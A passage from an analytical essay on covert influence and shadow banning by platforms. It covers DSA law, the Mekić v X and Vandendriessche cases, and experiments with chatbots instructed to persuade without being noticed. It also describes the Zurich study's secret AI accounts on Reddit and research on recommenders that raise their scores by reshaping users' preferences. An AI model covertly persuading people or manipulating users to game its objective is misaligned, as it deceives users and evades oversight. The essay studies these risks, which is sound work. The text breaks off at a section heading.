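If people resent the attempt to hide influence rather than the influence itself, open influence may remain more effective than this experiment suggests. When a platform announces a demotion, critics can object to the demotion, but they have no broken promise or secret instruction to point to.

### What concealment costs

Hiding an influence can also weaken it, as Salvi and colleagues found in their book-buying experiment. Besides the search engine, they tested chatbots that recommended books under different instructions.

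| How sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Higher placement in search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

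The last column shows the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent roughly halved both this accuracy and the chatbot's effect, which fell from 41 percentage points above chance to 21. To hide its intent, the chatbot presumably has to give up its most forceful recommendations.

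The warning and labels, by contrast, lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Open persuasion influenced more people than concealed persuasion, even though participants were much better at spotting it. If detection is treated as the first step towards resistance, this experiment supports the claim that people are less likely to detect hidden influence, but not the claim that it therefore persuades more of them.

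The ordinary persuasive chatbot did not disclose its purpose either, and it had the largest effect, so the results don't show that hidden influence is always weaker than open influence. Most participants noticed no bias, even though the chatbot made no special effort to hide it. An influence can go undetected because nobody is looking for it, and in that case staying hidden doesn't make it less effective.

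Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and could reconsider after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. After the reveal, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The drop was as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start. Hiding the sponsorship did not make the reaction worse, at least for a book worth about a dollar to the reader.

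The reaction can be much stronger when people feel experimented on. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go* (2026) reports that the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored them to traits inferred from users' earlier posts, such as age, ethnicity and politics.

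The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community in April. Users objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the principal investigator received a formal warning. Secrecy had protected the experiment from these reactions for four months, but it became one of the main complaints once users found out.

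Hidden influence can therefore delay resistance and make it stronger. Nobody knows how often that happens, because cases that stay hidden can't be counted. The total resistance depends on how likely people are to find out and how strongly they react when they do. Suppose an open measure prompts 10 complaints and a secret one prompts 200 if exposed. The secret one prompts fewer complaints on average if the chance of exposure is below 5%.

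### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a platform can influence people every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether small, hidden attempts at persuasion add up. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each person a chatbot for eight weeks.

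One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's attitudes vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

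This is strong evidence that secrecy alone doesn't make persuasion powerful. But the two methods differed in more than secrecy. The open conversation always addressed the policy, while the hidden arguments could appear only if the user brought it up. Someone who used the chatbot mainly for recipes might never have seen one. The hidden arguments may also have been weaker if the chatbot had to fit them into conversations about something else. A fairer test of secrecy would give two groups the same arguments equally often and tell only one group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

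For someone who wants to influence a whole population, the difference in exposure is part of the result. As Velez and colleagues point out, a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that experiments which assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. The same point also helps the hidden method, because it needs no consent. Let u be the share of users who would agree to the open conversation, and suppose they respond as the participants did. The average effect across all users is then:

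0.36 × u

The open method shifts the population less than the hidden method's 0.034 standard deviations if u, the share of users who agree to it, is below about 9%. If only one user in 20 agreed, the average shift would be 0.018 standard deviations, about half that of the hidden method. Open persuasion can therefore have a smaller total effect even when it is ten times as strong per person, though both totals would be small.

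The result is harder to apply to ranked feeds. A user can disagree with a chatbot's argument, but demotion makes content less visible without giving the reader an argument to reject. A platform can also adjust a feed on every visit, without waiting for the reader to raise a subject.

Repetition might make rankings more effective. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can increasingly shift opinions and voting preferences. But outside the laboratory, people also hear from friends, newspapers and other websites between exposures. These other sources may be one reason why two months of hidden argument achieved so little, and they would also weaken the effect of a biased feed.

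The eight-week experiment with arguing chatbots measured beliefs, but a platform can change what people see without changing their beliefs. When the demoted post in the ten-post feed dropped from second place to seventh, a reader who stopped after five posts missed it, regardless of their opinion on its subject. The post's author immediately lost that reader. The experiment cannot show whether missing the post later changes what the reader thinks.

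## Why hidden restrictions are hard to contest

Even with a good case against the platform, an author who loses readers to a hidden restriction has to notice it, prove that it exists, find out who decided on it, learn the reason and then obtain a remedy. Most of these steps are easier when the platform removes the content instead.

| Step | After a removal | After a hidden cut in reach |
|---|---|---|
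| Notice it | The platform sends an alert, and visitors find a gap | The audience shrinks, which happens for many other reasons |
| Prove it | Anyone who opens the link can confirm it | The link still works, and only the company has the scores |
| Find out who decided | The alert comes from the platform and may mention a legal demand | It could be a moderator, a classifier or an official who made a quiet request |
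| Learn the reason | The alert usually names a rule | There is no alert |
| Obtain a remedy | The platform can put the post back | The platform can lift the restriction, but nobody knows how many readers the author lost |

An author must get through all five steps to get a remedy, so the difficulties multiply. If authors had a 90% chance at each step, 59% would get a remedy. If secrecy cut the chance of noticing the restriction to 10% and the chance of proving it to 30%, and the other three chances stayed at 90%, only about 2% would.

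### Most suspicions are wrong

Reddit has long used shadow bans of the original kind, which hide everything a user posts, and it is one of the few places where users can find out for certain whether they are banned. A community called r/ShadowBan automatically approves posts by banned users, and a bot replies to tell each author whether they are banned. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) counted 94,173 of these checks, by 52,539 users, in the decade after the community opened in 2011. Only 3,247 of the checks, or 3.4%, came from users whom Reddit had shadow banned.

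The figure is only a rough measure of suspicion, because people can post in r/ShadowBan out of curiosity and many who suspect a ban have never heard of the subreddit. It also leaves out banned users who never suspected anything, so it can't be used to estimate how many notice. A user who failed this test could still have had a real grievance, for instance if a moderator had quietly removed one of their posts.

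The researchers also asked 500 users who had checked for a shadow ban in 2021 what had made them suspicious. The most common reason was lower engagement than expected (16%). Others cited a removed post (10.6%), a removed comment (6.2%) or having written something controversial (5.5%). Only 2.7% said their profile was invisible to a friend or in a private browser window, which is close to a proper test. Some of the symptoms were technical glitches that a shadow ban could not have caused. The survey excluded accounts less than six months old to avoid professional spammers, so the respondents were mostly ordinary users.

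Even careful users would often be wrong, because restrictions are rare and drops in engagement are common. Suppose a platform restricts 2% of its accounts, and that engagement falls sharply for 90% of the restricted accounts and 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 accounts, 180 of the 200 restricted ones see a fall, but so do 980 of the 9,800 others. If an account's engagement falls, the chance that the platform has restricted it is:

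180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 16%

A more specific sign would help. Suppose that, among accounts whose reach fell, 80% of the restricted ones have also vanished from search, compared with 1% of the others. That leaves 144 restricted accounts and about 10 others, so someone who sees both signs can be about 94% sure that the account is restricted. But this works only for delisting, because a demoted post still appears when a friend looks for it.

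Under these conditions, the company can easily deny restricting an account. If the owners of all 1,160 accounts complained and each received the same denial, it would be true for 84% of them. The other 180 would have a valid complaint, but an onlooker who had seen many mistaken complaints would reasonably believe the company.

Such suspicions are also widespread. Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, reported in 2022 that nearly one in ten social media users in the United States believed a platform had shadow banned them. The survey can't show how many were right, but it suggests that complaints from people who really were shadow banned have to compete with many others.

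The communication scholar Kelley Cotter calls it "black box gaslighting" when platforms use their exclusive knowledge of the algorithm to make users doubt what they have seen. As Leerssen explains, Cotter found that Instagram's statements on shadow banning avoided obvious falsehoods but never clearly defined the term. When Twitter denied shadow banning in 2018, it defined the practice as making posts undiscoverable to everyone except their author. That denial left open whether Twitter was downranking people without telling them.

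It is fair to call a denial "gaslighting" if the company knows the complaint is right or answers without checking. It is less fair if the company has checked the account and found no restriction, as it often would. The user can't tell these cases apart, which is a reason to judge a denial by whether it covers the specific account and every kind of restriction the company uses.

Decisions are easier to contest once people can see them. Leerssen reports that after YouTube began showing creators which videos it had demonetised, creators complained publicly that its decisions were inconsistent and discriminatory, and some moved to other platforms or asked viewers for donations.

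### What the Digital Services Act requires

EU law tries to solve the problem of noticing by making platforms tell people. The Digital Services Act, or DSA, defines content moderation broadly enough to include demotion as well as removal. Article 14 requires companies to set out their restrictions in their terms and conditions, in clear language. Under Article 17, a company that restricts someone's content has to send them a statement of reasons, which covers:

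- what the company did, and where relevant for how long and in which countries
- the facts it relied on, and whether software detected the content or made the decision
- the law or contract term it believes the content breaks
- how the user can challenge the decision

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. The six months begin when the platform informs the user of its decision, so a company can't use up that time by staying silent. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body. That body can't impose a binding solution, but users can still go to court.

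Platforms don't have to give reasons for restricting "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means advertising spam. Leerssen finds this exception surprisingly narrow. Spam can be truthful and still unwelcome, and a platform that had to establish deception before withholding reasons would have to fact-check an enormous number of adverts. Political spam doesn't qualify, presumably because lawmakers thought secret action against political speech was too dangerous.

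Article 17 also applies only if the company acts because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. A company could argue that a post it ranks lower as "low quality" breaks no term, so it owes the author no explanation. The broad wording of Article 14 makes this argument harder, since the company is supposed to put its restrictions in its terms, but a company could still dispute whether a given decision is moderation or ordinary ranking.

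These rights don't help users whom the platform never notifies. Users must know about a decision before they can complain to the platform or take the dispute to an outside body, so a breach of Article 17 also keeps them from using Articles 20 and 21. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) saw a serious lack of compliance with Article 17 across the major platforms. At the time, the European Commission was investigating whether Facebook and Instagram had met their duties when they demoted political content.

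### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, brought the first known court case on shadow banning under Article 17. In October 2023 he shared a news article on X about an EU plan to scan private messages for images of child abuse. The article quoted criticism of the plan, but X's software treated the post as possible child sexual exploitation. X stopped suggesting his account to people who typed his name, left his posts out of search results and hid them from the timelines of people who did not follow him.

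X did not tell Mekić about the restriction. He found out because other users said they could not find his account. He wrote to X twice and received a stock reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". Three months after the restriction, X's lawyers confirmed it in a letter. They said X had lifted it after deciding that the post broke no rule.

Mekić represented himself under the European small claims procedure. X argued that Article 17 covers restrictions on particular posts and not on whole accounts. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected this because hiding an account also hides its posts. X also objected that it handled too many posts to explain every decision, but the judge pointed out that the DSA places stricter duties on very large platforms. None of X's messages met the requirements of Article 17. The judge also held that a contract term letting X withdraw paid features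 at any time and for any reason was unfair to consumers, so X could not rely on it.

X had broken the law, but Mekić gained little from that finding. The judge refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully, because Mekić by then knew the reason for the restriction and had not claimed any harm from the breach. X's letter had helped its defence even though it was late and incomplete. The judge awarded Mekić $1.87, about the price of six days' subscription to X's premium service. Leerssen describes this as the first award of damages under the DSA, but the Court of Amsterdam based it on breach of contract, so the case does not establish what a platform would have to pay for secretly restricting a user who pays nothing.

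Mekić did better with data protection law. According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, the Amsterdam District Court ordered X to comply with his requests for his personal data a day before the small claims ruling. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* explains that the data included his reputation scores, the labels on his account and his entries in Guano, X's internal log of moderation actions. The court set a penalty of €4,000 for each day X failed to comply. X offered Mekić some of the material if he signed a non-disclosure agreement. He refused, and a later ruling upheld the penalty.

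X then released its notes on him with large parts blacked out, and appealed. He had received only about 10% of his data by the time the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against X in April 2026, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

Mekić took two and a half years to win access to X's records of a restriction that X had long admitted was a mistake. He had unusual advantages, including legal training and enough followers for someone to notice that he was missing. X had delisted him from search, which others could confirm by typing his name. Leerssen expects people with subtler demotions to struggle with the burden of proof and thinks they will need regulators' help.

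Regulators don't always help. The Dutch consumer and market authority turned down Mekić's request for enforcement in March 2025. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, a reply to questions from members of parliament, state secretary for justice Claudia van Bruggen (2026) explained that the authority sets its own priorities and may take into account that a civil court is already hearing a dispute. A user who sues may therefore lose the chance of having the regulator act.

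### Removals and a shadow ban in the same lawsuit

A Belgian case allows a closer comparison of removal and reduced reach, because one man challenged both. Facebook deleted several posts by Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament for the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, and in February 2021 it reduced the reach of his page. In court, Meta called the reduced reach a "restriction", while he called it a shadow ban. The Ghent Court of Appeal treated the two terms as synonyms, according to the translation in *Shadowbanning Unveiled* (Taimur, van Den Bosch and De Hert, 2024).

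The judges could assess the deletions by reading each post and comparing it with Facebook's rules. According to *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024), they found that the rules allowed Meta to delete posts showing blackface, Nazi book burnings and a person apparently relieving themselves in public. The rules did not allow Meta to delete a post about a terrorist attack, because the post condemned the attack and Facebook's ban applied to endorsements. All the deletions were still unlawful under data protection law, because Meta had not properly explained its automated decisions.

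Meta said it had imposed the shadow ban because of a combination of factors, including how many rules the page had broken and how badly, so there was no single post to examine. The court found the ban unlawful, partly because Meta had given Vandendriessche no way to contest it and could not show that a human had been involved. Meta told users when they broke a rule, but not what the consequences would be.

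The parties also disagreed about when the restriction had ended. Meta said it had lifted the restriction by the end of 2021. Vandendriessche produced figures showing that his reach rose after that but stayed well below its 2020 level. Meta answered that reach depends on what a page posts, how often it posts and how followers respond, and that a platform-wide change in 2021 had reduced the distribution of social content. The judges had earlier ordered Meta to lift the restriction or pay €1,000 an hour. But in their final judgment in June 2024, they accepted Meta's explanation and ruled that Vandendriessche had not proved that the restriction continued.

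Meta may well have been right, since all the other causes it named are real. But Vandendriessche had only a graph of his own reach, which can't show whether a penalty or a general change in ranking was responsible. Even for 2021, he could prove the restriction only because Meta admitted it, whereas nobody disputed whether Facebook had deleted his posts.

Vandendriessche received €27,279.03. For the shadow ban, the court counted what he had spent in 2021 on advertisements aimed at his own followers, whom his unpaid posts no longer reached. The shadow ban did not cover paid advertising, which the judges said gave the impression that Meta imposed only sanctions that did not hurt it financially. The court could calculate this loss because he had receipts, but someone who lost as many readers without buying advertisements would have found it much harder to put a monetary value on the loss.

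### Editorial freedom in the United States

American federal law gives users no general right to a notice or a reason when a platform restricts their posts. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts and required them to explain some of their decisions. The Supreme Court reviewed both laws in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). The majority reasoned that a platform's selection and ranking of posts by its own standards is expression protected by the First Amendment. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding how the Constitution treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, or whether the states could require explanations.

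The ruling makes it difficult for a state to forbid demotion, but it does not establish that platforms have a right to demote content secretly. A newspaper is free to choose which letters it prints, but that freedom does not entitle it to lie about how it chooses them. Some creators, rather than challenge the restrictions directly, have therefore accused platforms of misleading the public.

Courts have rejected false advertising claims over YouTube's restrictions. The conservative group Prager University sued after viewers who had switched on Restricted Mode, an optional filter for mature content, could not see some of its videos. A group of LGBTQ+ creators brought a similar claim. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *LGBTQ Content Creators False Advertising Claims Against YouTube Fail* explains that both claims failed because the courts held that YouTube's statements about its moderation policies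 were not commercial advertising or promotion. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether the statements were true.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and does not depend on that definition, opened an inquiry in February 2025. The FTC's *Request Public Comments Regarding Technology Platform Censorship* (2025) invited people to report platforms that "deny or degrade" their access to services, and named shadow banning and demonetisation as examples. The inquiry received more than 3,000 comments, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026).

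At the end of August 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was in the final stages of preparing a complaint against YouTube. Tubefilter's *A rumored FTC complaint would accuse YouTube of misrepresenting its content moderation* (2026) says the commission would argue that YouTube suspended channels, or demoted them in recommendations, for content that its rules had seemed to permit. The commission had not yet filed the complaint, and some of its career staff privately disagreed with bringing a case, according to Outlook Business' *The US Federal Trade Commission is nearing the end of a probe*.

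The free speech group FIRE objects that the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is trying to relabel editorial decisions he dislikes as deceptive trade practices, and that the First Amendment forbids this. The objection is strong if the commission complains only that YouTube applied a vague rule inconsistently, because someone would then have to decide which editorial decision was right. It is weaker if a company makes a specific factual claim, such as that it never limits the reach of posts for a certain reason, and its own records show that it does.

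Even a successful case over broken promises could make companies more secretive, because their lawyers might advise them to promise less and publish vaguer rules. The DSA avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish their rules and send notices even if they never promised to.

### When an official asks for less reach

In the United States, whether a restriction is legal depends on who was behind it. A platform may demote a lawful post on its own initiative, and government officials may try to persuade it to, but they breach the First Amendment if they coerce it. Techdirt traces this distinction between persuasion and coercion to Bantam Books, a Supreme Court case about book distributors. Lawyers call such informal pressure jawboning.

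Emails released in Murthy v. Missouri, a case about pressure from the Biden administration, showed that jawboning can be about reach as well as removal. In March 2021 Facebook told the White House that it was reducing the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination but did not contain misinformation it would act on. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them further harm. The platforms had begun to restrict such content before much of the pressure.

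That requirement is hard to meet even for someone whose post a platform has deleted. If the post was secretly demoted, its author has to discover the restriction, find out about a private conversation between the company and an official, and then connect the two. Few people could do this without a court order for the documents, and they can't get one until they have a plausible case.

Government pressure is much easier to prove when the result is a visible removal and the official takes credit for it. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, got Meta and Apple to remove groups and apps and boasted about it on Fox News. Techdirt reported in April 2026 that a court had found a First Amendment violation. If Bondi had quietly asked Meta to show the groups to fewer people, their members might have attributed the drop in reach to Meta's algorithm.

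In June 2026, Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz, senators from opposing parties, introduced the JAWBONE Act, a bill against jawboning. Techdirt's Mike Masnick expects that the bill, if passed, would expose the Trump administration to many lawsuits. But it would do little to help someone who never learned of the restriction.

### Does reduction protect speech?

Supporters of reach reduction argue that it is more lenient than removal. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg defended it as a way to stop hoaxes from going viral without making the company decide what people may say. People who want a demoted post can still find it, and if a classifier demotes a post by mistake, the author loses only part of the audience.

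The researcher Monica Horten argues that reducing a post's reach is arguably more restrictive than removing it, because users don't notice the reduction. Leerssen adds that platforms apply their least transparent measures to the borderline posts people disagree about most, which is where transparency is most needed.

Whether mistaken deletions do more damage than mistaken hidden restrictions depends on how often authors get their posts back. Suppose a platform acts by mistake against a post that would get 1,000 views. If it secretly halves the post's reach, nobody appeals and the author loses 500 views. If it openly deletes the post and restores it on appeal, the author might lose only 300 views before it returns. But an author who doesn't appeal, or whose appeal fails, loses all 1,000. In this example, deletion does less damage on average only if authors recover more than about 71% of wrongly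 deleted posts.

Recovery rates that high seem unlikely, because many people never appeal. Reduction therefore probably preserves more speech than removal in most cases, even when it is secret. However, openly halving the post's reach would preserve more than either removal or secret reduction. If the author appealed successfully at the same point, the post would lose 150 views. Reduction is more lenient because the penalty is smaller, and the company can keep the penalty small while telling the author about it.

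### Does secrecy stop spammers?

The best argument for keeping restrictions secret is that spammers may keep posting to nobody for weeks if they don't know they've been restricted, but can open a new account as soon as they find out. Notices also let them vary their messages until one gets through. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024), written after Mekić's case, criticizes Article 17 for forcing websites to explain themselves to trolls and says it appears to outlaw shadow bans against malicious users.

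Secrecy works less well against spammers who check whether they are restricted, and professional spammers have the most reason to check. Anyone can use Reddit's bot to find out whether they are banned, or look for a delisted account from a second account. A secret ban is likely to last longest for users who never think to check, including ordinary people the platform restricted by mistake. A mild demotion is harder to test for, so it is probably easier to keep secret.

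Leerssen suspects that platforms exaggerate the technical need for secrecy because secrecy also spares them bad publicity. Facebook secretly exempted high-profile accounts from its normal moderation, explicitly to avoid mistakes that could cause a scandal. That is a good reason to ask for evidence to support its concerns about spam, though it doesn't prove that those concerns are insincere.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked X for exactly that. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read X's unredacted notes on Mekić and examined its secrecy claims one by one.

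| What X wanted to hide | Could it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for adult or unsuitable content | No | X named only a general risk that he would get round its systems |
| Advertising labels | No | They did not reveal how the system worked |
| Spam labels | No | There were few, some were out of date, and X showed no concrete risk |
| Account security data | No | It added little to what he already knew |
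| Technical data | No | X spoke only in generalities |
| Employees' names | Yes | They are other people's personal data, and he did not want them |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes | They could show bots how fast X's systems respond, and the date was enough |

Most of X's claims failed once someone independent could test them. Two succeeded, including one about exact times that a layperson might easily have dismissed. The case concerned a single user who was plainly not a spammer, so a court might accept more secrecy in a dispute with a spammer. Van Bruggen reads the ruling as showing that grounds for refusal succeed only in exceptional circumstances, but stresses that the ruling depended on the facts of the case.

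### Ways to keep part of the secret

Lawmakers could let platforms hide restrictions from a different group of users. An older EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses doesn't require platforms to give reasons to a business that has repeatedly broken the rules. Leerssen points out that a platform can count past violations far more easily than it can judge whether an advert is deceptive. He also suggests treating new accounts differently, because spammers create them in bulk, or allowing more secrecy in enforcing rules against child abuse images than in enforcing rules against clickbait.

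Each of these exemptions has a drawback. "Repeated" violations can mean very few, since YouTube's copyright system increases its penalties after as few as three in six months. An exemption for rules against child abuse would have covered X's treatment of Mekić, even though his post was about privacy. Any exemption that depends on the platform's own classification will also hide mistakes in it.

Platforms could also tell people that they have been restricted without revealing exactly how they were detected. Article 17 requires both the notification and the explanation, and Leerssen criticises it for bundling them together. A short notice that a post is no longer recommended because the platform considers it spam would let an ordinary user begin an appeal, even if it didn't list the words or patterns that triggered the filter. Spammers would still learn from the notice that they need a new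 account, so this option protects the detection method but doesn't stop them from evading the restriction.

Delayed notice would also keep the ban secret for a while. If a platform notified restricted users after 30 days, spammers would waste up to a month before they knew, and other users would eventually be able to contest mistakes. The delay would be tolerable for an account restriction that might otherwise last for years, but it would make an appeal almost pointless for a post about an election the following week.

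Delayed notice can also weaken a person's legal claim. Mekić received something like it when X's lawyers wrote to him three months after the event, and because they had given him an explanation, the judge saw no remaining need for a declaration. If the law allowed delays, it would also have to let people obtain a ruling or compensation after the platform had lifted the restriction. Otherwise a company could restrict people in secret, disclose it once it no longer mattered and face no consequences.

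Platforms could also notify an independent body instead of the user. The body could see the full reason for a restriction without revealing it to spammers, and could look for patterns that no single user would notice, such as a filter repeatedly catching posts about child protection policy. But it would often lack the facts that show a decision is wrong, for example that a seller's picture shows onions or that an activist's slogan is a joke. Platforms report about 21 million decisions a day in the EU alone, so the body could examine only a tiny sample, and most people restricted by mistake would never hear from it.

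The body would be more useful as a judge of secrecy claims. A platform that wanted to withhold a notice or part of an explanation would have to show the body why, and the user would get everything the platform could not justify hiding. The Amsterdam judges did this for Mekić, but only because he sued, and he sued because other users told him he had disappeared from search.

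## Whether optimising systems favour covert influence

An optimising system is an organisation, algorithm or AI model that selects its actions by how well they score on a measured goal. A company that compares versions of its feed by how long people stay is one example, and a chatbot trained on users' ratings is another. Such systems might drift towards covert influence even if nobody means to deceive anyone. The argument has four premises:

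1. The system keeps whatever scores best on some outcome, such as time spent in the app.
2. Resistance lowers the score, because people complain, leave or give bad ratings.
3. People resist only the influence they notice.
4. Less noticeable methods are available, and they still work.

If all four are true of the same system, it will tend to keep the less noticeable methods and drop the others. Camouflage evolves in a similar way. Birds eat the moths they can see, so well-hidden moths become more common without any moth planning it.

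### When the quieter option scores higher

Let E be the effect of a measure, p the chance that people notice it and B what the backlash costs if they do. The measure's value to the company is then:

V = E − p × B

Suppose removing a post has an effect of 100 and a 0.9 chance of being noticed, while secretly reducing its reach has an effect of 60 and a 0.1 chance of being noticed. The last column of the table shows the same reduction in reach if the law requires the company to announce it, which raises the chance of being noticed to 0.9.

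| Cost of backlash (B) | Removal | Secret reduction | Announced reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 | 58 | 42 |
| 50 | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | −30 |
| 150 | −35 | 45 | −75 |

Secretly reducing reach becomes better for the company than removal once backlash would take away more than 50 points. The company doesn't have to value secrecy for this to happen, because it is giving up 40 points of effect to avoid a likely loss.

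Compulsory notice takes away reduction's advantage, because removal then scores 40 points more at every level of backlash. But it may also lead to harsher measures. If the penalty for backlash is between 50 and about 111, a company that would have secretly reduced the post now removes it. Above that, removal would lower the company's score, so the company leaves the post alone.

This result assumes that people object to an announced reduction as strongly as to a removal. If they object half as strongly, announced reduction is better than removal once B is above about 89 and is worth doing until B reaches about 133. A disclosure rule then pushes some companies towards mild, open measures.

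Secrecy can also make the backlash worse when it fails, as it did after the secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView. If the backlash against an exposed secret reduction is five times as large as the backlash against a removal, secret reduction beats removal only when B is above 100, and doing nothing beats both when B is above 120. Secret reduction is then the best option only in the much narrower range between 100 and 120.

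Real companies don't know these numbers, and different parts of a company consider different consequences. A manager may worry about a scandal next year, a product test may measure only this month's complaints, and a learning algorithm responds only to the feedback it receives.

### Managers who choose the quiet option

Managers can make this calculation deliberately. The platform employees Gillespie spoke to saw less political risk in reducing posts' reach than in removing them. Fear of scandal also led Facebook to grant secret exemptions to prominent accounts, although these exemptions protected the accounts rather than restricting them.

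Some critics go further and describe a deliberate change of tactics. Foundation for Freedom Online's *From Narrative Bans to Design Tweaks* argues that bans on prominent people and opinions provoked a public backlash, so the organisations behind them now promote downranking, which is harder to detect and challenge. The foundation is an advocacy group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry.

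The article cites no internal platform documents. Its main evidence is Better Feeds, a Knight-Georgetown Institute report that, according to the article, urges platforms to promote posts that appeal to people with different perspectives and to demote toxic ones. The article says the institute also promotes this advice to state lawmakers. Because the report is public advice from an outside organisation, it can't show why any platform chose downranking. A platform that followed the advice could still hide from authors which of their posts it had demoted, so the worry about secrecy is reasonable even though the evidence for a plan is weak.

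The dates also fit a mixture of bans and downranking better than a planned replacement of one by the other. Facebook and YouTube were reducing the reach of some posts years before the most famous bans, in January 2021. Meta cut back its demotions in January 2025, when the backlash against moderation was strong. According to the article, visible and invisible restrictions have always existed side by side.

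### Product tests that drop whatever people complain about

A company can also end up with hidden measures without comparing them to visible ones. Before it changes a feed, it can show the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another. If more users in the first group complain or leave, the company drops the change.

Suppose engineers propose 100 changes, half of which users would easily notice. Tests rule out 40 of the noticeable changes because complaints rise, but only five of the others. Of the 55 changes that survive, 45 are hard to notice, which raises their share from 50% to 82%. This happens even though no engineer proposed a change because it was hard to notice and no manager asked for secrecy.

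But a test like this can easily miss resistance from a small group. Suppose each version has a million users, and each group normally sends 2,000 complaints a week. If people complain independently of each other, the two totals will differ by more than 60 about a third of the time by chance. If the new version deletes posts by 1,000 authors and 50 of them complain, the company probably can't distinguish those complaints from chance variation. The deletions would then pass the test as easily as secret demotions, so the test favours quiet measures only when a noticeable change would annoy many people.

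Users whose feeds have become dull may spend less time on them, or leave, without ever suspecting that the company changed the ranking. A test that counts departures therefore penalises hidden changes too, contrary to the premise that people resist only what they notice. Complaints depend more on noticing than departures do, so a company's tests will favour secrecy more strongly if they count complaints rather than departures.

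X's acknowledgement that it constantly runs experiments on reach establishes that it tests such changes, but not which results make it drop one.

### Algorithms that learn from reactions

A ranking model trained on readers' reactions gets less negative feedback for omitting a post than for showing one, even when no one designs the system to hide anything. If the model puts an irritating post at the top of the feed, readers may block the author or mute the topic, and the model can learn from that. If it leaves out a post that readers would have valued, they have nothing to react to. The model loses the likes that post would have earned, but it can't learn about the loss unless it sometimes shows such posts.

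An algorithm can also raise its score by changing its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can score higher by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for example by driving away those with unusual tastes. They call an incentive hidden when the algorithm behaves as if the incentive did not exist, so "hidden" here means hidden from the algorithm, not from the public.

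One test of this used a simple prediction game in which a program guesses two numbers that are zero on average. Guessing zero for both gives the smallest average error in any one round. If the program guesses above 0.5 for one number, however, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, its average squared error then falls by 1 in the next round.

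Under ordinary training, the program passed the test by guessing zero, because that training never connected a guess with its later benefit. The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Copies that happened to guess high had lower errors later, so this process could select them, and the program now manipulated the game even though its goal had not changed.

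In a simulated news recommender, the second layer made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. This shows that an engineer can introduce such an influence by changing the training method, without changing the goal or meaning to influence anyone. It can't show how much real recommendations change users, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations changed them. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that they could not benefit from their own effects, worked in the simple games but not in the news recommender.

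Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a similar pattern when they simulated recommenders that maximise engagement over a long period. These recommenders pushed users' preferences towards a single point, perhaps because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Short-sighted recommenders, which consider only the next choice, did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers compared both with the drift users would show under random recommendations, and the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

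Both studies support the claim that influence doesn't require intention. Neither compared influence that users could notice with influence they couldn't, so they don't show that the algorithms would favour covert influence.

### Simulated shadow bans that look neutral

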